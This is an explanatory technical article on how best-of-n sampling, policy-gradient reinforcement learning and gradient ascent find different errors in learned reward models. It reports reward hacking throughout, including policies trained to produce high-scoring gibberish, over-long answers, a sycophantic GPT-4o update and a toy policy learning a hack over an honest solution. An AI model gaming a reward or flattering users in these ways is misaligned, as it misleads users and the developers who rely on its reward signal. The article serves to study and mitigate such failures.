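# How the choice of optimiser determines which failures of a learned reward model are found

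## Reward models, their errors and three ways to search for high scores

A reward model is a neural network that scores an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated picture. It learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs, and developers use its scores to steer a generative model toward outputs that people like. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of image generators use closely related methods. Every reward model makes errors. Most of them do no harm as long as nobody searches for high-scoring outputs, but developers use reward models for exactly that, and the search also finds outputs that score well without being good.

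The three main ways researchers search for high reward-model scores are best-of-n sampling, policy-gradient reinforcement learning and gradient ascent on the inputs. These methods may find different errors in the same reward model.

### Learning scores from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a reward model's training data from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers that answer. The record holds a prompt x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, but no rating of how good either answer was, so the training procedure has to infer scores from choices.

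The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring a to b depends only on the difference between their scores, r(x, a) − r(x, b). Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

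If the preferred answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model assigns the observed choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the network strongly to reverse the order. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding 100 to every score would not change these probabilities or losses, so a score of 40 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers.

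The network is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer, which turns the model's representation of the prompt and answer into one number. Image reward models are built the same way. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes HPS and PickScore, which start from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and ImageReward, which starts from a similar network, BLIP. These networks are differentiable from end to end, so anyone who has the weights can compute how a small change in the input would change the score.

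Developers test a reward model by holding out some human comparisons and counting how often its ranking agrees with the human one. This measures accuracy on pairs from the same distribution as the training data, but optimisation soon produces outputs from a different distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between the reward model's accuracy on these two distributions. The second distribution shifts as optimisation proceeds, so no test set collected beforehand can establish how accurate the reward model will be on the optimised model's outputs.

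The distinction also affects what extra data can do. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound on the error of RLHF with a separate term for this mismatch. More comparisons can improve the fit on the training distribution, while comparisons closer to the optimised model's outputs can reduce the mismatch. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that two reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently when the inputs change.

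### Proxy reward, gold reward and KL divergence

The policy is the model that generates outputs or, more precisely, the probabilities with which it produces each possible output for a given prompt. The initial policy is the policy before any optimisation against the reward model. The proxy reward is the learned score that the optimiser maximises, and the gold reward is the standard of true quality used to check the proxy reward.

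Human judgement would be the obvious gold standard, but it is too expensive to collect at every step of an experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then compute the gold reward of any answer without human labelling. As they acknowledge, this setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

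Both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning led to overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. According to Lambert, an overoptimised policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward no longer matches what people wanted. One example is an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, it called this powerful and encouraged them.

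To say how far optimisation has moved a policy, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each output y it compares the probability π(y) under the optimised policy with the probability π₀(y) under the initial policy:

KL = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Suppose the initial policy gives short and long answers to a prompt equally often, and optimisation against a reward model that overrates length raises the share of long answers to 90%. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one. If a policy always gave one particular answer that the initial policy gives once in a thousand tries, the divergence would be ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. If the initial policy could never give that answer, the divergence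 would be infinite.

To keep the policy close to its starting point, RLHF commonly subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the current and initial policies. For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula gives this divergence from n. But KL divergence measures only how improbable the new outputs were under the initial policy, so it does not distinguish a move toward better answers from a move toward nonsense. Gao and colleagues also warn against using it to compare the amount of optimisation done by different optimisers.

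### Failures on and off the manifold

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static rather than a natural picture. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes the manifold hypothesis as the claim that high-dimensional data of interest often lie on a surface (a manifold) with fewer dimensions than the space around it. When a reward model gives an output a wrongly high score, the failure is on-manifold if the output resembles natural data and off-manifold if it does not.

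The distinction comes from research on image classifiers. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for small changes that would make a classifier mislabel a picture. When they followed the classifier's gradient through pixel space, the changes looked like random noise and left the manifold almost at right angles. They then used a generative model to keep the search on an approximation of the manifold. They still found errors, but the changes were now meaningful. For example, a handwritten 8 lost its tail and a pullover lost its collar. They concluded that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors, while robustness to the noise-like changes did not depend on how well the classifier generalised. If the same holds for reward models, more comparisons of the usual kind should reduce on-manifold failures and may do little about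 the others. Both searches used gradients, so whether a search leaves the manifold depends on which variables it can change, not just on whether it follows a gradient.

For text, excessive length is a familiar on-manifold failure, since an answer can be too long even when every sentence is good English. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

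Zhang and colleagues found an off-manifold failure in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score highly on it, but applied a fixed shuffle of the vocabulary to the language model's output before scoring, so that ordinary sentences reached the reward model as gibberish. After training, the gibberish averaged 43.78 points, against 17.48 for answers written by GPT-5, and all 800 test responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42, so high-scoring gibberish is evidently rare and took a search to find. That search used only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, so methods that use those gradients are not the only ones that can find off-manifold failures.

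The image examples look different from one another. When Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning on HPS, it drifted toward garish, over-saturated pictures that are still recognisable as pictures, so they lie roughly on the manifold. In *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a generator by following the gradient of ImageReward, and the generator's pictures filled with high-frequency noise, a fine-grained pattern that natural images lack.

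Some failures fit neither description well. Hong and colleagues also got pictures of warped tennis rackets and of a human body merged with a bear's head. Any small patch of such a picture could pass for part of a photograph, even though the whole picture could not. In 202 pairs of one sound and one defective picture, HPS scored the sound picture higher 108 times, barely more often than chance.

Cases like this show that "manifold" is an idealisation. A mathematical manifold has the same dimension everywhere and never branches, and Jones and Lanners (2026) observe in *Computing Diffusion Geometry* that most real data meet neither condition. For example, three lines that meet like the letter Y are low-dimensional but do not form a manifold. The idealisation fits text even less well. Language models represent each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The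 statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject the manifold hypothesis for the embeddings of four language models. The looser idea of resemblance to natural data still applies, and it is a matter of degree.

### What each search has to go on

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent outputs from the policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the scores matters. The policy does not change, and a high score on one draw does not affect the next.

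Policy-gradient reinforcement learning also works from scores, but after each batch of samples it updates the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, then samples again from the updated policy. A quirk that raises the reward slightly becomes more common, and later samples can contain more exaggerated versions of it. After thousands of rounds, the policy may produce outputs that the initial policy would almost never have produced.

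Gradient ascent on the inputs uses the slope of the score at a particular input. This slope, the input gradient, states for every number in the input how the score would change if that number rose a little. For the picture above, a single score is one number and the input gradient is 786,432 of them. The search takes a small step in the direction of steepest increase and repeats. Nothing in that rule keeps the result close to what a generator would make, or to what a person would recognise. (Text needs an extra device, because there is no such thing as a slightly different word.)

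The three search methods can also be combined. Li and colleagues used a pathwise gradient, passing the slope of the reward back through the picture into the weights of the generator that drew it. This uses the same detailed information as an input gradient, but it can reach only pictures that the generator can be made to draw. The noise in their results shows that this restriction may give little protection once the weights can change.

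### Goodhart effects and the meaning of robustness

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into several mechanisms, three of which matter here. In the regressional effect, selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for the noise that separates the proxy from the gold reward. In the extremal effect, selection pushes outputs into a region where the proxy and gold rewards are no longer related as they are for ordinary outputs. In the adversarial effect, an agent exploits the proxy to serve its own goals.

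*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of gold reward. With this regressional effect alone, more selection never lowers the average gold reward. When gold reward does fall, Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to be the main cause.

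A search can leave the reward model's training data while staying on the manifold of natural text. For example, an essay in reply to a yes-or-no question is natural text, but it may lie far outside the comparisons from which the reward model learned that longer answers are better. Extremal effects can therefore occur on the manifold as well as off it, so the distinction between regressional and extremal effects does not match the one between on-manifold and off-manifold failures.

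If each search finds different errors, it is hard to say what makes a reward model "robust". The Skywork model failed on all 800 responses from a search built to reach gibberish, although it ranked first on a benchmark of ordinary answers and gave random tokens low scores. Calling a reward model robust could mean only that a particular optimiser, starting from a particular policy and spending a particular amount of effort, finds nothing seriously wrong. It could also be a broader claim about the reward model itself, one that holds whichever optimiser is used. Evidence for the narrow claim supports the broad one only to the extent that the errors one search finds predict the errors another would find.

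## Best-of-n sampling: choosing among the policy's own outputs

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, but it returns some outputs more often than a single draw would and others less often, so it amounts to a new policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities of this policy, assuming that no two outputs have the same score.

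### The distribution that selection produces

For a given prompt and a possible output y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n draws do. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, the winner scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that the winner is y itself:

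πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, from the lowest score to the highest. For n = 4, the formula changes these to 0.8%, 64.8% and 34.4%. The lowest-scoring answer is almost never chosen, because it wins only if all four draws produce it.

The top answer became 3.4 times as likely, and no answer could have become more than 4 times as likely. The procedure can return y only if it draws y at least once, and the chance of doing so in n draws is at most n times the chance in one draw. Therefore πₙ(y) ≤ n π₀(y), where π₀ is the initial policy. The same bound holds for any class of outputs. If answers that contain an invented quotation make up 1% of single draws, they make up at most 10% of best-of-10 results.

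Few outputs come close to the maximum increase in probability, a factor of n. If each output is improbable, selection multiplies its probability by about n uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of draws that score below it. With n = 1,000, an output at the very top becomes 1,000 times as likely, and one at the 99.9th percentile becomes 368 times as likely. An output at the 99th percentile becomes 23 times less likely, because about ten of the 1,000 draws usually score higher.

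### How far selection moves the policy

Since no output becomes more than n times as likely, the KL divergence from the initial policy cannot exceed ln n. A slightly longer calculation gives a tighter limit. If scores vary continuously, the percentile u of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the highest of n percentiles has the density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between these two distributions is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, so

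KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers, including Gao and colleagues, had used the right-hand side as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. The calculation treats every percentile as a separate outcome, but an output with a substantial probability covers a range of percentiles, and selection cannot favour the top of that range over the bottom. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n.

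The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For long answers, δ is usually tiny. If δ is one in a billion and n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.002 nats. The error can be large for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already far too high at around n = 20.

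The divergence grows only logarithmically with n, so reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws.

| Draws (n) | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Chance of drawing a one-in-a-million output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% |

### Which failures it can find

The last column of the table comes from 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that something with probability p turns up at least once in n draws. If a failure has a one-in-a-million probability and the reward model scores it above everything else, best-of-n finds it in about 0.1% of searches at n = 1,000 and about 6% at n = 60,000. A 50% chance of finding it would take about 693,000 draws.

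Once the policy has produced a failure, the failure must also outscore every other draw to be returned. Suppose that one ordinary answer in 1,000 outscores the one-in-a-million failure. At n = 60,000 the search will typically include about 60 such answers, so it won't return the failure even when the policy produces it. The most favourable choice is about n = 1,000, and even then the search returns the failure less than 0.04% of the time. More draws therefore help to find failures at the very top of the reward model's ranking but make all other failures harder to find.

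These figures are for a single prompt. A developer who runs best-of-1,000 on 1,000 prompts draws a million samples, and if the failure is equally likely on each prompt, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

Best-of-n sampling is very unlikely to find the high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. If a normal language model gave each token in a 50-token string of gibberish a probability of one in a thousand, it would write that string about once in 10¹⁵⁰ draws. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ equally unlikely strings scored just as well, the chance of getting any of them in a given draw would be about one in 10⁵⁰.

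Best-of-n can find a flaw if the policy already produces it at a rate not too far below one in n and the reward model scores the flawed outputs higher than the policy's good ones. Needless length is a typical example. In practice, best-of-n cannot find failures that the policy almost never produces, however badly the reward model mis-scores them. It can still find some off-manifold failures. If an image generator botches one picture in a hundred, the samples for best-of-100 will include one unnatural picture on average.

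### Why selection still overoptimises

Although best-of-n stays close to the policy, its results can get worse as n grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain this through the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Similarly, best-of-n tends to select an answer that the reward model overrates, which is the regressional effect.

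Gao and colleagues' calculation showed that this effect alone need not lower the gold reward. The gold reward falls only if the outputs with the very highest scores are worse than those scoring just below them.

Even a small share of badly overrated outputs can make best-of-n perform worse as n grows. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it worthless (a gold reward of 0), but the reward model scores it above all others. The reward model ranks the remaining outputs correctly, and their gold rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average gold reward of best-of-n is then 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1), which rises from 0.50 for a single draw to 0.94 at n = 31, then falls to 0.90 at n = 100 and 0.37 at n = 1,000. Each extra draw adds about the same 0.1% risk of picking up the flaw, while its benefit shrinks roughly as 1/n². In this example the best n is about 1/√p, where p is the probability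 of the flaw, so a one-in-a-million flaw would not start to lower the average until n was around 1,000.

### Regret: how bad it can get

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits on this damage. They measure regret, the average gold reward of some better policy π* minus that of best-of-n. Their bound depends on two properties of the situation:

- the reward model's error ε, which is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and gold reward over ordinary draws from the initial policy
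- the coverage coefficient C, which is the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over the outputs of π*. If π* always gives one particular answer that the initial policy gives once in 100 draws, C is 100.

If gold rewards run from 0 to R and n is large enough relative to C, the regret is at most a constant times

R C ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term covers the risk that none of the n draws is as good as what π* would have produced, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term is the loss from overoptimisation, which follows from the n-fold bound. Since no output becomes more than n times as likely, the mean squared error on the selected outputs is at most nε², so the typical error is at most ε√n.

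An error of 0.05 looks small on a scale from 0 to 1, but with n = 100 it makes the second term 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of this order can occur, up to logarithmic factors, using a case where the errors fall on outputs that are rare under the initial policy. For instance, a reward model might score 1% of the initial policy's outputs 0.5 too high and the other 99% correctly. Its root-mean-square error would be only 0.05, but 63% of best-of-100 searches would include at least one overrated output.

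Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks no faster than ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a regret proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these regrets are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n comes close to the optimum if π* makes no single output much more likely than the initial policy does, but Huang and colleagues expect this condition to be far from met in general.

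InferenceTimePessimism is an alternative to best-of-n sampling, motivated by the view that n controls two things at once: how many candidates the search considers and how strongly it trusts the reward model. The method separates the two. It computes a threshold from the scores and accepts a candidate with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A separate parameter β controls how cautious the method is, and no output becomes more than about R/β times as likely as it was under the policy, however many candidates there are. With the right β, the method's regret matches the theoretical optimum up to a constant, and this guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

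These worst-case results show that a reward model with a low average error can still fail badly under selection, but not how often real reward models have their errors where they do the most harm.

### What happens as n grows

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the rise and fall of gold reward with a toy example in which an output at proxy percentile u has a gold reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u). Gold reward is highest at about the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the 100th. The average gold reward is 0.19 for a single draw and peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13. It falls back to 0.19 at n = 156 and to 0.03 at n = 1,000.

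This curve can turn more than once, although they also state a theorem that it turns at most once for any bounded gold reward. Suppose that outputs are good (1) if they fall between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy reward or above the 99.99th, and bad (0) otherwise. The average gold reward is then 0.49 for a single draw, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem holds if the gold reward has a single peak as the proxy percentile rises, as in the toy example. A developer who doesn't know whether the gold reward has this shape cannot infer what a larger n would do from seeing it improve up to some n.

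In their experiments with trained reward models, the gold reward changed in several different ways as n increased. Following Gao and colleagues' set-up, they used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold standard and trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell. This happened even with clean labels, but it was more pronounced when they corrupted 25% of the labels and more apparent with less training data. With other proxies, the gold reward fell from the start, so n = 1 was best. In a few cases it stayed flat or fell at first and improved only at large n.

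One remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the proxy reward. A small λ makes the choice almost random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In one test, the proxy was deliberately made wrong only among the top 5% of 60,000 summaries of a Reddit post. With 50 draws, the chance of including at least one of those top summaries is 92%. From about n = 50 upwards, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved around 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n. The method used to choose λ needs gold rewards for a sample of outputs, so it works only where someone can check true quality at least once.

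Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, arrived at the same selection rule while trying to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. They add random noise to each score and select the output with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, this is exactly soft best-of-n with λ = 1/σ. As n grows, the probability of each output approaches a value proportional to π₀(y)e^(r/σ), which is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight σ. If scores run from 0 to R, no output can become more than e^(R/σ) times as likely as it was under π₀, even with unlimited draws. In their experiments with four reward models and two language models, ordinary best-of-n deteriorated as n grew, but noisy selection did not.

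### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Soft best-of-n gives all high scores slightly less weight. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead try to identify the answers whose scores should be trusted less. Their results give some evidence about which reward-model errors selection exploits.

They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and OASST, an open reward model, as the proxy. The gold reward was whether the final answer was correct. To measure how unfamiliar an answer is, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using the policy's own answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The network's prediction error is larger for answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the proxy reward before selecting. They ran this with up to 512 draws on GSM8K, on the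 harder maths problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

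On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. All the candidates came from the policy itself, so the answers that the reward model overrated were not gibberish. In one example, the question was how much more laundry one person does than another. Among 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the highest score to a long step-by-step solution that calculated "half as much as Sarah" as half as much as David, and so got 50 pounds instead of 100. Its final answer was also not in the required format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. For a different question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first.

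The choice of features made a large difference. When Yu and colleagues trained the small network to predict the features of a randomly initialised network, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never got above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's features. Larger networks that predicted the reward model's features more accurately did slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to those networks also predicting well on unusual answers. Both results fit the idea that selection was exploiting answers that were atypical for the policy in ways that the reward model's features reflect.

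However, the penalty alone beat the reward model alone on all three benchmarks, and it also beat the combination on two. The penalty favours answers that resemble the policy's usual ones, without assessing their quality. On these tasks, such answers are probably more often correct and in the right format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for typical answers, which would help with any weak reward model, rather than from detecting this reward model's particular errors. A task where the best answers are unusual would distinguish the two explanations, because the penalty would then count against good answers as well as overrated ones.

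## Policy-gradient reinforcement learning: many small moves away from the initial policy

Unlike best-of-n sampling, policy-gradient reinforcement learning changes the policy after every batch of samples. Each change is small, but a training run makes hundreds or thousands of them.

### Learning from the scores of samples

The goal is a high average proxy reward, J = Σ π(y) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The gradient of J gives the small change in the policy's weights that would raise this average fastest. The weights affect π(y) but not r(y), so the gradient is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). Nobody can compute this sum directly for a language model, because there are far too many possible outputs. Lambert shows how a rule from calculus, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ln π(y), turns it into something more useful:

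∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y)

This is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. Training multiplies r(y) by ∇ln π(y) for each sampled output and takes the mean. Statisticians call ∇ln π(y) the score function, hence the name score-function estimator. (It has nothing to do with the reward model's scores.)

For each sample y, ∇ln π(y) is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely, and the reward sets how far the weights move. The estimator uses the reward's value but not its gradient.

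An output outside the batch adds no term to the gradient estimate. If a string of gibberish would score 1,000 points but no sample contains it, the update is the same as if the string scored zero. The update may still make the string more or less likely, because the probabilities of all outputs depend on the same weights and must add up to 1.

In practice, training subtracts a baseline b from each reward. Without it, if all rewards were positive, each update would push up the probability of every sampled output, and the gradient estimate would be very noisy. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because Σ π(y) ∇ln π(y) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The difference r(y) − b is called the advantage of output y.

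Rare outputs would have little influence even if training could take every output into account. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a July 2026 post from the research group Geodesic, shows this for a simple policy that stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each output. The gradient for each logit is the output's probability times its advantage. An output with a probability of 50% and an advantage of 0.1 has a gradient of 0.05, while a one-in-a-million output with an advantage of 10 has a gradient 5,000 times smaller.

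### What PPO and GRPO add

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for RLHF. It uses each batch for several weight updates, typically one to four, and after the first of these the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between each token's current probability and its probability when the batch was drawn. It maximises the average of

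min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old one. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the push continues.

Clipping makes training more stable, but it only weakly limits how much the policy can change. It applies to each token separately, so if every token in a 50-token answer reaches the limit of 1.2 times its old probability, the answer becomes 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times as likely. The limit also resets with every batch. However, Lambert points out that a token outside the clipping range receives no gradient, which can keep a policy from learning an important reasoning step that was initially improbable.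 Clipping could keep a policy from learning an improbable exploit in the same way.

PPO gets its baseline from a value network, another copy of the model trained to predict the remaining reward at each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, doesn't use a value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

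Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for a group of 16. An answer that scores 1,000 points above 15 equal ones gets an advantage of 3.9, and so does an answer that scores 0.01 points above them. This limits the effect of a single extreme score, but it also means that a tiny quirk of the reward model can strongly affect training when the answers are otherwise equally good. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

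Both algorithms can include a KL penalty. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward token by token, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss. According to Lambert, the penalty has become less common as developers have moved from learned reward models to rewards based on automatic answer checks, and many codebases for training reasoning models switch it off.

### How updates compound

Suppose one output in a million contains an exploit, a flaw that the reward model scores far above everything else. With 512 samples per step, the exploit first appears after about 2,000 steps on average. Until then, policy-gradient training is no more likely to find it than best-of-n with the same number of draws.

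Policy-gradient training and best-of-n differ in what happens after the exploit first appears. Suppose that each time the exploit appears, the update doubles its probability. The second appearance then takes about 1,000 more steps, the third about 500, and so on. After roughly 3,900 steps in total, half of them spent waiting for the first appearance, the exploit turns up about once per step, and eight more doublings bring it to half of all outputs. If each appearance raised the probability by only 10%, the process would take about 21,500 steps. Best-of-n with the two million draws used in 3,900 steps would produce the exploit about twice, and the chance of producing it on the next draw would still be one in a million.

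Many training runs are too short to find and reinforce an exploit this rare. A run of 1,500 steps would have a 54% chance of sampling it at least once, and little time to reinforce it. But an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 would appear after about 20 steps and be common after about 40.

The calculation also assumes that the exploit's probability stays the same until it is first sampled. That probability can fall as other outputs gain probability at its expense. It can also rise before the full exploit is sampled, if milder versions already earn some reward. Suppose an exploit combines 20 stylistic quirks, each of which occurs independently in 10% of answers. All 20 occur together about once in 10²⁰ draws, which is far too rare for best-of-n to find. Policy gradients would also have nothing to reinforce if only the full combination scored well. But if each quirk raises the score by itself,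 training can make all 20 more common at once, because each appears in about 51 of the 512 samples in the first batch.

The Geodesic post illustrates how the initial policy affects what training finds. In one of its toy models, a policy can solve tasks honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time, or use a hack that always earns full reward. If both start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the policy learns the honest solution first, then shifts toward the hack with longer training. With small batches and large updates, runs from the same initial policy can learn different behaviours, depending on what they happen to sample in the first few steps. Two training runs against the same reward model may therefore expose different errors.

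Training can also amplify habits that the reward does not target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s(y) measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω(y) be the factor by which an update multiplies the output's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

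The trait becomes more common if the outputs that show it gain probability overall. If no output shows the trait, s is zero everywhere, so the covariance is zero and the update cannot make the trait more common.

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, which was an answer that another person had suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The reward had no errors, but following the hint was correlated with being right. A reward model biased toward agreement would strengthen the same habit directly.

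### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π₀)

and there is a formula for the best possible policy. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

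When one output scores d points more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^(d/β). A lead of 14β multiplies those odds by about 1.2 million. The table shows the effect on a one-in-a-million exploit if all other outputs share the same score.

| Exploit's lead in reward | Odds multiplied by | Final probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
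| 5β | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 10β | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 14β | 1.2 million | 55% | 6.9 |
| 20β | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |

The penalty protects almost completely against the exploit up to a threshold, beyond which the protection quickly falls to almost nothing. By comparison, best-of-1,000 could raise the exploit's probability to at most 0.1%, however high the exploit scored.

A reward model that performs well on the initial policy's outputs can still lead training to a bad answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a prompt with three possible answers. The initial policy gives two of them 49% of the time each, and the reward model ranks these two correctly. It gives the third answer 2% of the time, and this answer is the worst but gets the highest score. The reward therefore looks informative at first, but if the worst answer scores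 3.2β higher than the best one, the optimal policy makes the two equally likely.

The formula gives the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Gibberish that the initial policy writes once in 10¹⁵⁰ draws would need a reward lead of about 345β to dominate π*. Even if it had that lead, the policy would not sample it during training, so there would be no score to learn from.

### Catastrophic Goodhart: when the penalty fails

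*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows theoretically that a small KL divergence does not always guarantee that optimisation has improved the gold reward. The result concerns a proxy reward equal to the gold reward plus a heavy-tailed error, where the probability of ever larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

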